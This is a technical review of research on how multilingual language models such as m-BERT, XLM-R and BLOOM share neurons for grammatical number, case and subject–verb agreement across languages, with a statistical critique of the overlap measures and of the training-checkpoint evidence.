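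Of the 3,196 comparisons, about 14% were significant in m-BERT, 30% in XLM-R-base and 42% in XLM-R-large. Number and part of speech accounted for more than four fifths of the significant comparisons in XLM-R-large.

Stańczak and colleagues name comparison, polarity and number as the attributes with the most sharing. Number is by far the best supported of the three. The comparison figures come from only five languages (Czech, Finnish, German, Slovak and Swedish), and the polarity figures come from three (Czech, Slovak and Turkish), where the 0.33 comes from a single pair of languages.

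### Why an average pair fails the test

In m-BERT, two languages share on average 10 of their top 50 neurons for number. Two random sets would share at least that many with a probability of only 0.00077. Even among 666 pairs of random sets, the chance that at least one pair would do so is about 40%.

The pair still does not count as significant. Its probability is ten times the strictest Holm–Bonferroni threshold for 666 tests, 0.000075. The probability of sharing 11 neurons is 0.00016, which is also too high, and the probability of sharing 12 is 0.00003, which is low enough. The threshold rises with each pair that passes. About 266 pairs passed for number in m-BERT, which raises the threshold to 0.05/400, or 0.000125, so a pair with 11 shared neurons still fails.

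The same pair would pass with fewer tests. Animacy has 28 pairs, so the first threshold is 0.0018 and 10 shared neurons are enough. If Stańczak and colleagues had tested number in only five languages, as they did for the comparison attribute, 9 would have been enough. This explains how the average overlap can be three times chance while most pairs are not significant. It also means that pairs in the table reach significance more easily for attributes that few languages mark.

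The effect is too small to explain the largest contrasts. In m-BERT, a language pair needs 12 shared neurons to pass for number and 11 for mood, but 40% of pairs pass for number and none pass for mood. Among attributes with more than 100 pairs, the differences in the table mostly reflect differences in measured overlap.

A bigger uncertainty is whether random sets are the right comparison. Some neurons may rank highly for almost any attribute, and Antverg and Belinkov saw signs of this in XLM-R. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), which studied neurons for facts, used a stricter baseline. It measured the overlap between the neurons for a fact in one language and those for the same fact in another, then subtracted the overlap expected between neurons for *different* facts. The equivalent here would be to subtract the overlap between, say, the neurons for Spanish number and those for Finnish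 tense. Stańczak and colleagues compared their sets only with random ones, so some of the overlap in XLM-R may be unrelated to the attribute being studied.

### Complete sharing could also look like 20%

Two languages could share every neuron that carries grammatical number and still show an overlap of 20%, so that figure doesn't establish that four fifths of these neurons are separate. Suppose that 250 of m-BERT's 768 neurons carry grammatical number, and that they are the same 250 in every language. If the search picks 50 of them more or less at random in each language, the selections for two languages will have $50^2/250 = 10$ neurons in common on average, which is 20% of the 50 picked.

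The assumption that so many neurons carry an attribute is plausible. With 50 neurons picked at random, the probe that Stańczak and colleagues retrained for every set removed 36% of the uncertainty on average. If only a few dozen neurons carried the information, most random sets would contain two or three of them, and the probe would probably do much worse.

Some neurons are clearly better than others, so the search does not really pick at random, and complete sharing should give somewhat more than 20% overlap. How much more depends on how stable the rankings are. One could measure this by splitting the Spanish treebank in half, ranking the neurons on each half, and counting the overlap. If the two halves shared only 15 of 50 neurons, 10 shared with Finnish would be a lot. Stańczak and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

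### Which languages share more

Stańczak and colleagues found that in XLM-R-base, a language's average overlap was higher with languages in its own genus than with languages outside it. A genus is a group of closely related languages, such as Baltic or Slavic. Similar grammar is one possible reason, but languages in a genus also share vocabulary, and their treebanks often follow similar conventions.

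Close relatedness can't explain most of the sharing for number. The languages in the study form at most 87 same-genus pairs for number, 45 of them Slavic, but about 266 pairs were significant in m-BERT and 493 in XLM-R-large. Even if all the same-genus pairs were significant, at least about 179 of the significant pairs in m-BERT and 406 in XLM-R-large would join languages from different genera. For case, only about 30 pairs were significant in m-BERT, and the sample contains more than 40 same-genus pairs, so case neurons might be shared only among close relatives.

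Languages from "different genera" can still belong to the same family, and 32 of the 42 languages in the appendix are Indo-European. Of the other ten, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese contribute data only on part of speech. The evidence that number neurons are shared is therefore strongest within Indo-European.

Stańczak and colleagues also compared overlap with syntactic similarity, taken from the URIEL database of language features. The correlation was positive for every attribute except polarity, and highest for animacy. But the eight languages with animacy labels are Basque and seven Slavic languages. Syntactic similarity mainly separates Basque from the others, so the animacy correlation mostly repeats the effect of genus.

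The number of values matters too, at least for case. Languages with more cases tended to share fewer case neurons, with a rank correlation of about −0.4 in both sizes of XLM-R and −0.34 in m-BERT, according to Stańczak and colleagues' published figures. The limit of 50 neurons probably explains some of this. In a language with two cases, all 50 can help distinguish them, whereas in Finnish they have to cover more than a dozen. For most other attributes the correlation was weaker, and for number and person it was slightly positive. The pattern also does not extend to comparisons between attributes, since part of speech has many values and yet 70% of its pairs were significant in XLM-R-large.

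### Languages with more training data

Stańczak and colleagues describe the correlation between a language's overlap and the amount of training text in that language as "very high", but their coefficients are more modest, ranging from −0.16 for case to 0.65 for animacy, both in m-BERT, with a median of 0.29. For number, the coefficients are 0.17 in m-BERT, 0.21 in XLM-R-base and 0.30 in XLM-R-large.

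Several of the highest values also come from very few languages. If each language counts as one data point, a rank correlation across eight languages has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the 0.65 for animacy is not significant. Still, 26 of the 27 coefficients are positive. More data probably goes with more overlap, but the link is weak for most attributes.

The cause is also unclear. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that more text leads to better representations, which are then more entangled across languages. Another possibility is that the model encodes a poorly covered language less cleanly, which makes its neuron ranking noisier. That noise alone would lower the language's overlap with every other language. Small treebanks would have the same effect, and languages with little text online often have small treebanks. *Alignment without Transfer* addressed a similar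 problem by comparing only checkpoints whose factual accuracy was within one percentage point. Matching languages by probe accuracy would provide the same kind of control here.

Stańczak and colleagues note that language relatedness and training data also predict how well a model trained on a task in one language performs it in another. They suggest that increasing neuron overlap might help languages with little data. They did not measure performance on any such task, so they did not establish whether overlap causes better transfer.

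### Does a larger model share less?

XLM-R-large had lower overlap than XLM-R-base on average, and Stańczak and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to encode grammatical information in different neurons for different languages. But the table shows the opposite for the two attributes with the most pairs. The share of pairs with significant overlap rose from 0.51 in the base model to 0.74 in the large one for number, and from 0.27 to 0.70 for part of speech.

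Part of the explanation is that chance overlap falls as a layer gets wider, from 3.3 neurons out of 768 to 2.4 out of 1,024, so a pair of languages needs fewer shared neurons to be significant in the larger model. For grammatical number, the threshold is 12 in XLM-R-base and 10 in XLM-R-large. A pair that shares 11 in both models is significant only in the larger one, so the average overlap can fall even as more pairs become significant.

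Wider layers also make raw percentages misleading. An overlap of 20% in XLM-R-base and one of 15% in XLM-R-large are both 3.1 times chance. The percentage would fall by the same amount even if every language used the same neurons. If the same 250 of 768 neurons carry grammatical number in every language, two random picks of 50 from them would overlap by 10 neurons on average, or 20%. The same proportion of 1,024 is about 333 neurons, and the average overlap would be 7.5, or 15%. A lower percentage in a wider model therefore need not mean that the languages share less.

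The decline seems real for most attributes. The share of significant pairs fell for 11 of the 14, even though a pair needs fewer shared neurons to count as significant in the larger model. Excluding number and part of speech, the share fell from about 23% to 14%. Gender dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 and tense from 0.23 to 0.12, while case barely changed.

Part of speech is the clearest exception, and it is not among the nine attributes in the plots where Stańczak and colleagues compare the two model sizes. The lower threshold explains some of its rise, but it could explain all of it only if about 370 pairs were in the narrow range that passes in one model and fails in the other. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that measured sharing fell for most attributes, but not all, from XLM-R-base to XLM-R-large.

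### The compression explanation

Stańczak and colleagues propose that models share neurons across languages because their capacity is limited. A small model that has to handle a hundred languages doesn't have the capacity for separate plural neurons in each, so it learns to reuse them. A larger model has room to keep languages separate. This would also fit the higher overlap in XLM-R-base than in m-BERT, because XLM-R-base is trained on more text with layers of the same width.

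Neither comparison isolates the cause. m-BERT and XLM-R-base differ in vocabulary and in the kind of training text, as well as its quantity. XLM-R-large has twice as many layers as XLM-R-base, so its last layer may serve a different function. Compression also doesn't obviously explain why languages with more data should overlap more, so Stańczak and colleagues appeal instead to the quality of the representations. A fairer test would train models of several sizes on the same text and correct the overlap for width. The three BLOOM models in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) come closer, since they share a tokenizer and were trained on the same amount of text.

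Later work has returned to the idea without settling it. Riemenschneider and Frank found that BLOOM's feed-forward neurons for concepts such as "house" and "earthquake" became more alike across languages as training went on. They interpret this as compression, and cite a 2020 finding by Dufter and Schütze that too many parameters may make a model less multilingual. But a model's size stays the same throughout training, so the growing similarity does not show that a shortage of parameters caused it. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* found that adding matched translations to the training text made little difference to sharing, and suggests limited capacity as a more likely cause.

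Evidence from a much larger model suggests the opposite. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. If sharing came mainly from a lack of space, the larger model should share less. Still, a larger model could share more features between languages even as its top 50 hidden dimensions overlap less, because a feature is a pattern of activation that can extend over many neurons. Anthropic's example also concerned the meaning of words like "small" and "large", not their grammar.

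## Neurons for subject–verb number agreement in five languages

The overlap counts so far concern properties of single words. A neuron that responds to the ending *-s* could rank highly for number in Spanish even if the model did not represent which words in a sentence belong together. Subject–verb agreement is a stricter test because it is a relation between two words. In English, *smiles* is right after "the author" and wrong after "the authors", while the reverse is true of *smile*. Each verb form is right half the time, so a neuron that registers only the verb's number, or only the subject's, cannot distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the model has to compare the two numbers.

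To choose the right verb form, a language model has to find the subject, which isn't always the nearest noun. In "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins", the verb must agree with *key*, not *cabinets*. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLAMS, a dataset of matched correct and incorrect sentences in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian, generated from small grammars. The dataset covers seven constructions and uses translations of the same words where possible.

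De Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, used two of these constructions to look for agreement neurons in m-BERT and XLM-R-base. In the short-distance sentences, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The author smiles". In the long-distance sentences, another verb phrase separates them, as in "The author knows many different foreign languages and likes to watch television shows", where *likes* is the tested verb. They ran the correct and incorrect versions through the model, kept the verb's vector from one layer, and labelled it grammatical or ungrammatical. They then ranked the layer's 768 hidden dimensions by their relevance to this label, once with LINEAR and once with PROBELESS, and compared the top 100 across languages.

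De Varda and Marelli compared neurons within a single layer to avoid a false positive. The 12 layers of m-BERT have 9,216 hidden dimensions, so two random sets of 100 dimensions would share about one. But if both languages handled agreement in layer 8, their top neurons would mostly come from that layer, and chance alone could produce 13 shared neurons. The overlap would look 12 times larger than chance even though the languages had only a layer in common. Before comparing neurons, the researchers looked for the layer from which a classifier best detected agreement errors. This was layer 8 for short distance and layer 9 for long distance in m-BERT, and layer 7 for both in XLM-R.

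### How many neurons the languages share

The table gives the average number of neurons shared by two languages, calculated from the published counts for the ten pairs, and the number in the top 100 for all five languages. The last column shows how much of the LINEAR classifier's total weight falls on its top 100 neurons.

| Model and distance | LINEAR, per pair | LINEAR, all five | PROBELESS, per pair | PROBELESS, all five | Weight on the top 100 |
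|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT, short | 24.6 | 3 | 33.1 | 3 | 35% |
| m-BERT, long | 28.4 | 4 | 42.9 | 10 | 43% |
| XLM-R, short | 28.6 | 6 | 24.2 | 4 | 49% |
| XLM-R, long | 42.1 | 10 | 57.5 | 27 | 58% |

De Varda and Marelli report the first average as 24.9, slightly above what their own counts give. Both figures are almost twice the 13 neurons expected by chance. Under LINEAR, 35 of the 40 comparisons between two languages are significant at the 5% level, and 32 would remain significant after Holm–Bonferroni correction. The overlap is therefore real, but in m-BERT about three quarters of the top 100 neurons for one language are missing from another language's list.

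Languages also seem to share neurons for properties other than grammar. Marelli and De Varda report in *The emergence of semantic and syntactic units in massive multi-language models* that several languages share neurons for how pleasant and how exciting a word's meaning is.

### Chance overlap among five sets

The formula for two sets extends easily to five. A given neuron has a probability of 100/768 of entering one language's random top 100, and of $(100/768)^5$ of entering all five. With 768 neurons, the expected number in all five sets is

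$$768 \times \left(\frac{100}{768}\right)^5 \approx 0.029.$$

Three shared neurons are therefore about 104 times the number expected by chance, and ten are about 348 times. These ratios are much larger than the twofold or threefold enrichment for pairs, mainly because the expected number shrinks with every language added. They are also based on the assumption that the five languages' rankings are unrelated, which the overlap between pairs already rules out.

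A better comparison assumes that each language's top 100 neurons are a random sample from one shared pool of useful neurons. With a pool of 407, two languages would share 24.6 neurons on average, which matches m-BERT at short distance, and all five would share about 0.36. The observed number shared by all five is three, about eight times as many, so a few neurons seem to be useful in every language more consistently than the pairwise overlaps would suggest. For XLM-R at long distance, the same calculation gives about three neurons shared by all five languages, compared with the ten observed.

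### Why long-distance agreement shows more overlap

The overlap was larger for long-distance agreement in both models and under both rankings. De Varda and Marelli suggest that the models rely more on shared neurons to process complex sentences. They repeated the analysis with equal numbers of sentences because the long-distance rankings had used 800 per language instead of 280. The long-distance overlap in m-BERT then rose from 28.4 to 33.8.

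However, the long-distance sentences contain an extra clue to the subject's number. In the example above, *knows* is singular, so the model could detect the error in *like* by comparing the two verbs, without using *author*. The greater overlap may therefore have little to do with distance.

The weights in the last column of the table suggest another explanation. A classifier's ranking is probably more stable when it concentrates its weight on a few neurons, and stable rankings overlap more even if the languages share no more neurons. Under LINEAR, the four conditions are in the same order by weight as by average overlap, though the middle two are nearly tied.

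For long-distance agreement, XLM-R shares more neurons across languages than m-BERT under both ranking methods. For short-distance agreement, it shares more under LINEAR but fewer under PROBELESS, with 24.2 neurons per language pair compared with 33.1 for m-BERT. De Varda and Marelli's conclusion that XLM-R shares more regardless of the ranking method therefore holds only for long-distance agreement.

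### Why Hebrew shares least

Hebrew usually shared the fewest neurons with the other languages. Under LINEAR, pairs with Hebrew shared 18.5 neurons on average in m-BERT at short distance, compared with 28.7 for pairs without it. In XLM-R at long distance, the averages were 27 and 52. The exception was XLM-R at short distance, where Hebrew was about average and German shared the fewest neurons.

One possible reason is that the models are worse at Hebrew. Mueller and colleagues found that in simple sentences, m-BERT gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one 100% of the time in English but only 70% of the time in Hebrew. They point out that all of m-BERT's languages share a vocabulary of 110,000 word pieces, and that it was trained on Wikipedia, where most of the largest editions are in Latin script. Poor coverage of Hebrew would make the Hebrew ranking noisier.

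But this can't be the whole explanation. Russian scored 65% on simple sentences, even lower than Hebrew, yet Russian and French shared 40 neurons in m-BERT at long distance, more than any other pair. In XLM-R, the Hebrew classifier was 17 percentage points below average at short distance, where Hebrew's overlap was normal, but only 4 points below at long distance, where its overlap was about half that of the other pairs.

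De Varda and Marelli point instead to features of Hebrew itself. Hebrew is a Semitic language, while the other four are Indo-European. It forms many words by fitting vowels between the consonants of a root, and tokenizers can't isolate such a root because they cut words into consecutive pieces. This may matter less for number than for other attributes, because Hebrew usually marks the plural of a present-tense verb with a suffix, as in *kotev* ("writes") and *kotvim* ("write"). Since Hebrew spelling omits most vowels, the written plural is the singular plus two letters.

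Differences in sentence structure may also matter. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement in four generative models. An intervention trained to change the verb's number in one language usually worked in others, but it worked less well the more the two languages differed in syntax. This study did not include Hebrew. Hebrew was the only non-Indo-European language in the neuron study, so the effects of its family, word structure, script and amount of training text can't be separated.

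### Single neurons that detect agreement errors

De Varda and Marelli looked for individual neurons that matter in all five languages by averaging each neuron's absolute LINEAR weight over the languages. They picked four neurons with high averages, one for each combination of model and distance. They tested these neurons on a construction they had not used for the selection, as in "The surgeons behind the architect smile". For each language, they trained a classifier whose only input was one neuron's value. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

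| Neuron | Selected on | Average accuracy, five languages | Accuracy in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT 6533 (layer 8) | Short distance | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| m-BERT 7674 (layer 9) | Long distance | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| XLM-R 5621 (layer 7) | Short distance | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| XLM-R 5066 (layer 6) | Long distance | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best neuron, number 5066 in XLM-R, had an accuracy of 0.84 in French, which raised its average considerably. In the other four languages it averaged about 0.59. This makes it a weak detector, but for one number out of 768 to carry any information about whether two separate words agree is notable.

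De Varda and Marelli also tested whether these neurons are informative in Italian, a language they had not used to select them. They generated 3,200 Italian sentences by rule, half of them with the wrong verb form, and trained new classifiers on them. The classifier for neuron 5066 was right 64% of the time, while those for randomly chosen neurons from the same layers averaged between 51% and 54%. Of the selected neurons, only 7674 did not score significantly above chance. Italian is closely related to French, however, so it is not a hard test. Because the classifiers were newly trained on Italian, the result also does not show that neuron 5066 encodes errors in the same direction in Italian as in French.

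### Redundancy, and what the removal test measured

De Varda and Marelli then tested whether these neurons are necessary. They trained classifiers on a whole layer, with and without the selected neuron. Accuracy hardly changed in any language. Removing neuron 5066, for example, changed it from 90.5% to 90.4% in English and from 83.0% to 83.3% in Hebrew.

The reason is again redundancy. Even the randomly chosen neurons usually detected agreement errors slightly better than chance, and many weak detectors can add up to a strong one. If 767 neurons were each right 54% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right nearly 99% of the time, and losing one more would make almost no difference. Real neurons do not make independent mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

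In this test, de Varda and Marelli removed a neuron from the input of a classifier, not from the running model. The test shows that the rest of the layer still contains the information, but not whether m-BERT or XLM-R would predict a different verb without the neuron, because they never measured the models' own predictions. The verb was also in the model's input throughout, so the neurons they found respond to an error that is already in the sentence. The model may use other neurons to predict the verb.

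### Ranking neurons by their effect on the verb

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Aaron Mueller, Yu Xia and Tal Linzen left the verb out of sentences and measured how each neuron affected the model's choice between the singular and plural forms. They studied m-BERT and XGLM, a generative model trained on many languages, using sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and, for some tests, Finnish.

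Take the prompt "The doctor near the cars", where *observes* is right and *observe* is wrong. The measure starts from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{observe})}{p(\text{observes})}$$

The researchers then ran the model on "The doctors near the cars" and recorded the value of one neuron. They put that value into the run on the original prompt, left every other neuron at its original value, and calculated the new ratio $y'$. The neuron's effect is the relative change,

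$$\frac{y' - y}{y}.$$

Suppose the model at first gives *observe* a probability of 0.1 and *observes* 0.4, so the ratio $y$ is 0.25. If the new neuron value changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio doubles to 0.5 and the effect is 1. A positive effect means the neuron shifts the model towards the verb form that fits the subject. Unlike ablation, this method gives the neuron a value it takes in a real sentence.

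For each language and construction, the top-k set was the 30 neurons with the largest effects anywhere in the network, out of 9,984 in m-BERT and 25,600 in XGLM. These totals equal the number of hidden dimensions in all layers plus the initial word embeddings. Two random sets of 30 would have an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one neuron in m-BERT and about a 3.5% chance in XGLM.

In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significant for every construction. In m-BERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences in which words separate the subject from the verb. Even in XGLM, the overlap was much smaller between languages than between constructions within one language. Mueller, Xia and Linzen conclude that most agreement neurons are language-specific in both models. They use "language-specific" for neurons that affect agreement in only one language,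 not for neurons that are active mainly on that language's text.

The contrast between the models is smaller than it sounds. By the hypergeometric formula, one shared neuron out of 30 is enough to pass the 5% threshold in XGLM, while m-BERT needs two. The chance level also covers the whole network, a problem de Varda and Marelli avoided by staying within one layer. They also found that multilingual models handle agreement in similar layers across languages, so some of the significant overlap in XGLM could come from shared layers instead of shared neurons. In the extreme case, if all 30 neurons for each language came from the same XGLM layer of 1,024, two random sets would share at least one neuron more than half the time.

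### Why the two studies disagree about m-BERT

De Varda and Marelli found clear overlap in m-BERT, but Mueller, Xia and Linzen found little. The choice of languages doesn't explain the difference, since English and French appear in both studies. These two languages shared 39 of their top 100 neurons for short-distance agreement under LINEAR, the most of any pair in that condition.

The two studies measured different things. A neuron can respond to a mismatch between a subject and a visible verb without helping the model choose a missing verb. This difference may be especially large in m-BERT. For simple agreement, changing a well-chosen group of m-BERT's neurons raised the ratio $y$ by a factor of about 340, but changing all the neurons, which amounts to changing the subject, had almost no effect. Mueller, Xia and Linzen suggest that many other neurons have weak effects in the opposite direction.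 So m-BERT contains much more information about agreement than its choice of verb shows.

The test could also easily miss sharing that is spread over many neurons, because it compares only the top 30 in each language. Suppose the same 1,000 of m-BERT's 9,984 neurons affected agreement in both English and French, each with about the same effect. The two top-30 sets would share 0.9 neurons on average, and fewer than a quarter of such comparisons would have the two shared neurons needed for significance. Redundancy makes this worse, because changing one neuron while its near-copies keep their old values understates the group's combined effect.

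The rankings were also somewhat unstable within a single language. When Mueller, Xia and Linzen replaced the English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the top neurons for the same construction changed noticeably, more in m-BERT than in XGLM. This instability alone would lower the overlap between languages. Some of the neurons probably respond to particular words as well as to agreement.

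The low overlap in m-BERT is therefore weak evidence for separate agreement neurons. XLM-R had the largest overlaps in de Varda and Marelli's study, but Mueller, Xia and Linzen had to leave it out because their method requires each noun and verb to be a single token, and XLM-R's tokenizer splits many of them into several.

### Agreement in later generative models

Newer models provide clearer evidence that languages share some of the components that handle agreement. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Google's Gemma 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs in English and Spanish. In both languages, the same attention head passes the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Feed-forward neurons then use this signal to promote the singular or plural verb form. One of them, neuron 2069 in layer 13, promotes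 plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative, in both languages, for the verbs they tested. But in layer 17 they found neurons that contribute to the choice only in Spanish.

Researchers studying many more languages have so far looked at attention heads. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared 29 languages in models from five families. They copied the output of one head at a time from a prompt with one subject pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how much this restored the verb form that fits the first pronoun. The important heads were much more alike among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject than between those languages and the four whose verbs don't. English resembled the first group more in the third person singular, the only place where its regular verbs change. The researchers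 prompted the models directly for a conjugation, so the models may use somewhat different heads in ordinary sentences. The experiment also did not test the feed-forward neurons that process the heads' output.

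## How neuron overlap changes during training

All the overlap counts so far come from fully trained models, so they do not show when languages come to share neurons or whether sharing helps the model. Stańczak and colleagues suspected that it does, since further training on an English task might also improve the model's French if the two languages use the same neurons for number. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* tested this idea by counting shared neurons at several points in the training of BLOOM and comparing the counts with how well the model did in other languages on a task it had learned in English.

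BLOOM is a family of generative models that BigScience, an open research project, trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience also published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Wang, Minervini and Ponti used the versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, known as 560m, 1b1 and 1b7. All three have the same number of layers, but their layers have 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 hidden dimensions, respectively.

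The method was the same as in the 43-language study, with the same kind of probe and 50 neurons for each attribute, but the sample had only 13 languages. Chance overlap is 4.9% in the 560m model, 3.3% in 1b1 and 2.4% in 1b7.

### Overlap by layer

The researchers first probed seven evenly spaced layers of the finished 560m model. Neuron overlap across languages was highest for number and gender, peaking at layers 13 and 17 of 25. Overlap for case, mood and tense varied less from layer to layer. The table gives their averages and the languages with data for each.

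| Attribute | Languages | Pairs | Average overlap | Times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Arabic, Basque, Hindi, Tamil, Urdu | 10 | 7% | 1.4 |
| Mood | Arabic, Catalan, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 10 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Tense | Catalan, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Tamil | 15 | 15% | 3.1 |

The overlap for case and mood is barely above chance. Under a hypergeometric test, a pair of languages must share at least 6 of 50 neurons (12%) for the overlap to be significant at the 5% level, but the average pair shares only 3.5 for case and 4 for mood.

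The overlap for tense may be higher partly because four of its six languages are Romance, which makes six of the 15 pairs closely related. If those six pairs shared 30% of their neurons and the other nine were at chance, the average would still be 15%. Among the languages used for case, only Hindi and Urdu are close relatives. The overlap for finiteness, definiteness and voice also rose or fell sharply around layer 9, but these changes could easily be noise because the averages come from only three language pairs for finiteness and one each for definiteness and voice.

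For all 11 attributes, overlap fell steeply at the last layer, but Stańczak and colleagues found significant overlap there in m-BERT and XLM-R. Wang, Minervini and Ponti attribute the difference to what the models learn to predict. In an encoder, a word's last-layer vector still represents that word, whereas in a generative model it is used to predict the next token, which belongs to a particular language. Riemenschneider and Frank found a similar pattern for BLOOM's concept neurons, whose overlap was concentrated in layers 10 to 17 and fell in the final layers. Low overlap at the last layer of a generative model is therefore weak evidence about overlap in the layers below.

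### Why overlap seemed to collapse

Wang, Minervini and Ponti limited their checkpoint analysis to number, gender and part of speech, and measured overlap at layers 13 and 17. Overlap rose steadily, as they expected, only in the 1b7 model. In 560m it fell almost to zero at step 600,000, and in 1b1 it did the same at step 400,000 before recovering. At those steps the models also did worse in English, and their accuracy in other languages was mostly no better than chance. The researchers suggest that smaller models are more likely to pass through bad configurations during training, but they acknowledge that the saved checkpoints might be faulty.

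For 560m, a faulty file is the more likely explanation. TingchenFu, a user on Hugging Face, which hosts the checkpoints, reported each checkpoint's perplexity on English text in *There might be some thing wrong with the 500,000 and 600,000 step*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A value of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The perplexity was 50 at step 400,000 and 320,322 at step 600,000. BLOOM's vocabulary has only about 250,000 tokens, so the later checkpoint did worse than picking tokens at random.

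The finished model also works properly. According to the file history of BigScience's *bloom-560m*, it comes from step 659,500. If the collapse were real, the model would have lost its ability in English and regained it within the last 59,500 steps. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two of the 560m checkpoints because they appeared to be corrupted.

The 1b1 checkpoint is harder to judge. Some of BLOOM's files are wrong, since Wang, Minervini and Ponti found pairs of identical checkpoints under different step numbers and removed them. In a post titled *Please, check the intermediate models you uploaded seriously!!!*, ErikaaWang, whose account also hosts the study's code, asked BigScience to check that the remaining files belonged to the right steps. But the collapse may be real, because earlier work by Blevins and colleagues (2022), which the study cites, found a similar dip at one checkpoint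 of XLM-R. If both collapses come from bad files, there is no longer any reason to think that sharing grows steadily only in larger models. The evidence for steady growth in 1b7 comes from four usable checkpoints.

The compression explanation predicts more sharing in smaller models, and 560m did have the highest overlap of the three sizes for most of training. However, its chance overlap is also twice that of 1b7, so the raw percentages make the difference look larger than it is, as they did for the two sizes of XLM-R. The choice of layers may also favour 560m, because the researchers picked the layers where that model's overlap peaked and used the same layers for the other two.

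### Does overlap predict transfer?

Wang, Minervini and Ponti trained every checkpoint in English on part-of-speech tagging and inference. In the inference task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then measured zero-shot transfer by testing inference in seven other languages and tagging in 11, without giving the model any examples of the tasks in those languages.

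They then correlated transfer with overlap in two ways. The pairwise figures have one data point for each language at each checkpoint, consisting of the language's overlap with English and its accuracy on the task. The averaged figures have one data point per checkpoint.

| Model | Usable checkpoints | Inference, pairwise | Inference, averaged | Tagging, pairwise | Tagging, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
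| 560m | 6 | 0.57 | 0.81 (not significant) | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1b1 | 8 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 1b7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.40 (not significant) | 0.53 | 0.26 (not significant) |

Wang, Minervini and Ponti conclude that shared neurons are closely tied to transfer. But a checkpoint that fails at everything has low overlap and low accuracy, and one such checkpoint is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose that five working checkpoints have an average overlap of 20% and an average accuracy of 60%, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points and no correlation at all between the two measures. Add one failed checkpoint with an overlap of 5% and an accuracy of 33%, which is what guessing achieves on the inference task. The correlation across all six is then

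$$r = \frac{\frac{5}{6}\cdot 15 \cdot 27}{\sqrt{\left(5\cdot 2^2 + \frac{5}{6}\cdot 15^2\right)\left(5\cdot 3^2 + \frac{5}{6}\cdot 27^2\right)}} \approx 0.92.$$

These figures are invented, but the averaged correlations in 560m and 1b1 could have arisen in a similar way. The earliest checkpoints add to the problem, because 560m still had a perplexity of 392 after 1,000 steps and could hardly do well on either measure.

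The 1b7 model is the fairer test because it had no collapse. Its averaged correlations are weak, but that is little evidence against the hypothesis, since with four data points a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant. Its pairwise correlations are about as strong as those of 560m, so failed checkpoints can't explain the whole link.

Relatedness to English might explain the rest. French is closer to English than Tamil is, and BLOOM was trained on far more French, so French could have both higher overlap and better transfer even if neither affected the other. The pairwise test also overstates significance because it treats languages from the same checkpoint as independent. For natural language inference in the 560m model, it counts seven languages at six checkpoints as 42 observations.

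The published correlations do not separate any effect of neuron overlap from the effects of the model's competence and how closely the languages are related. A stricter analysis would drop the failed checkpoints, compare each language only with itself at other training steps, and hold English accuracy constant. If transfer to French still improved when French overlap rose, competence and relatedness would no longer be obvious explanations.

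### Sharing that grows after accuracy levels off

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) provides better evidence that sharing is more than a by-product of general competence. It examines a BLOOM model of about a billion parameters after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. Its method is different: it uses a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of several checkpoints using the same 16,384 features, so a single feature can be followed through training.

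For subject–verb agreement in each language, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall without each feature, and compared the ten most important features across languages. Overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens and slightly lower at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. By 341 billion it was clearly higher, even though accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion, so the way the model processed agreement had continued to change. The doubtful checkpoint at step 400,000 does not affect this result, since it falls at roughly 200 billion tokens, between the checkpoints compared here.

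The individual features changed in the same direction. Early in training, one feature detected the main verb of a clause only in English. Other features covered several languages from the start, such as one for relative pronouns that responded to English *that* and *who* and to Spanish *que*. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. Most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets, so even the ten features with the largest effect on agreement include some that have little to do with grammar.

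Riemenschneider and Frank saw a comparable change in neurons for concepts. By the end of training, any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 concept neurons in the 560m model. They also identified the neurons for a concept such as "earthquake" from Spanish text, set them to their typical values and let the model write without a prompt. The model wrote mostly in Spanish at step 10,000, but by step 400,000 it wrote mostly in English, still about the concept. The neurons had apparently stopped encoding the language as well as the meaning, though the experiment does not show whether the same happens to neurons for number or tense.

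### Raising alignment on purpose

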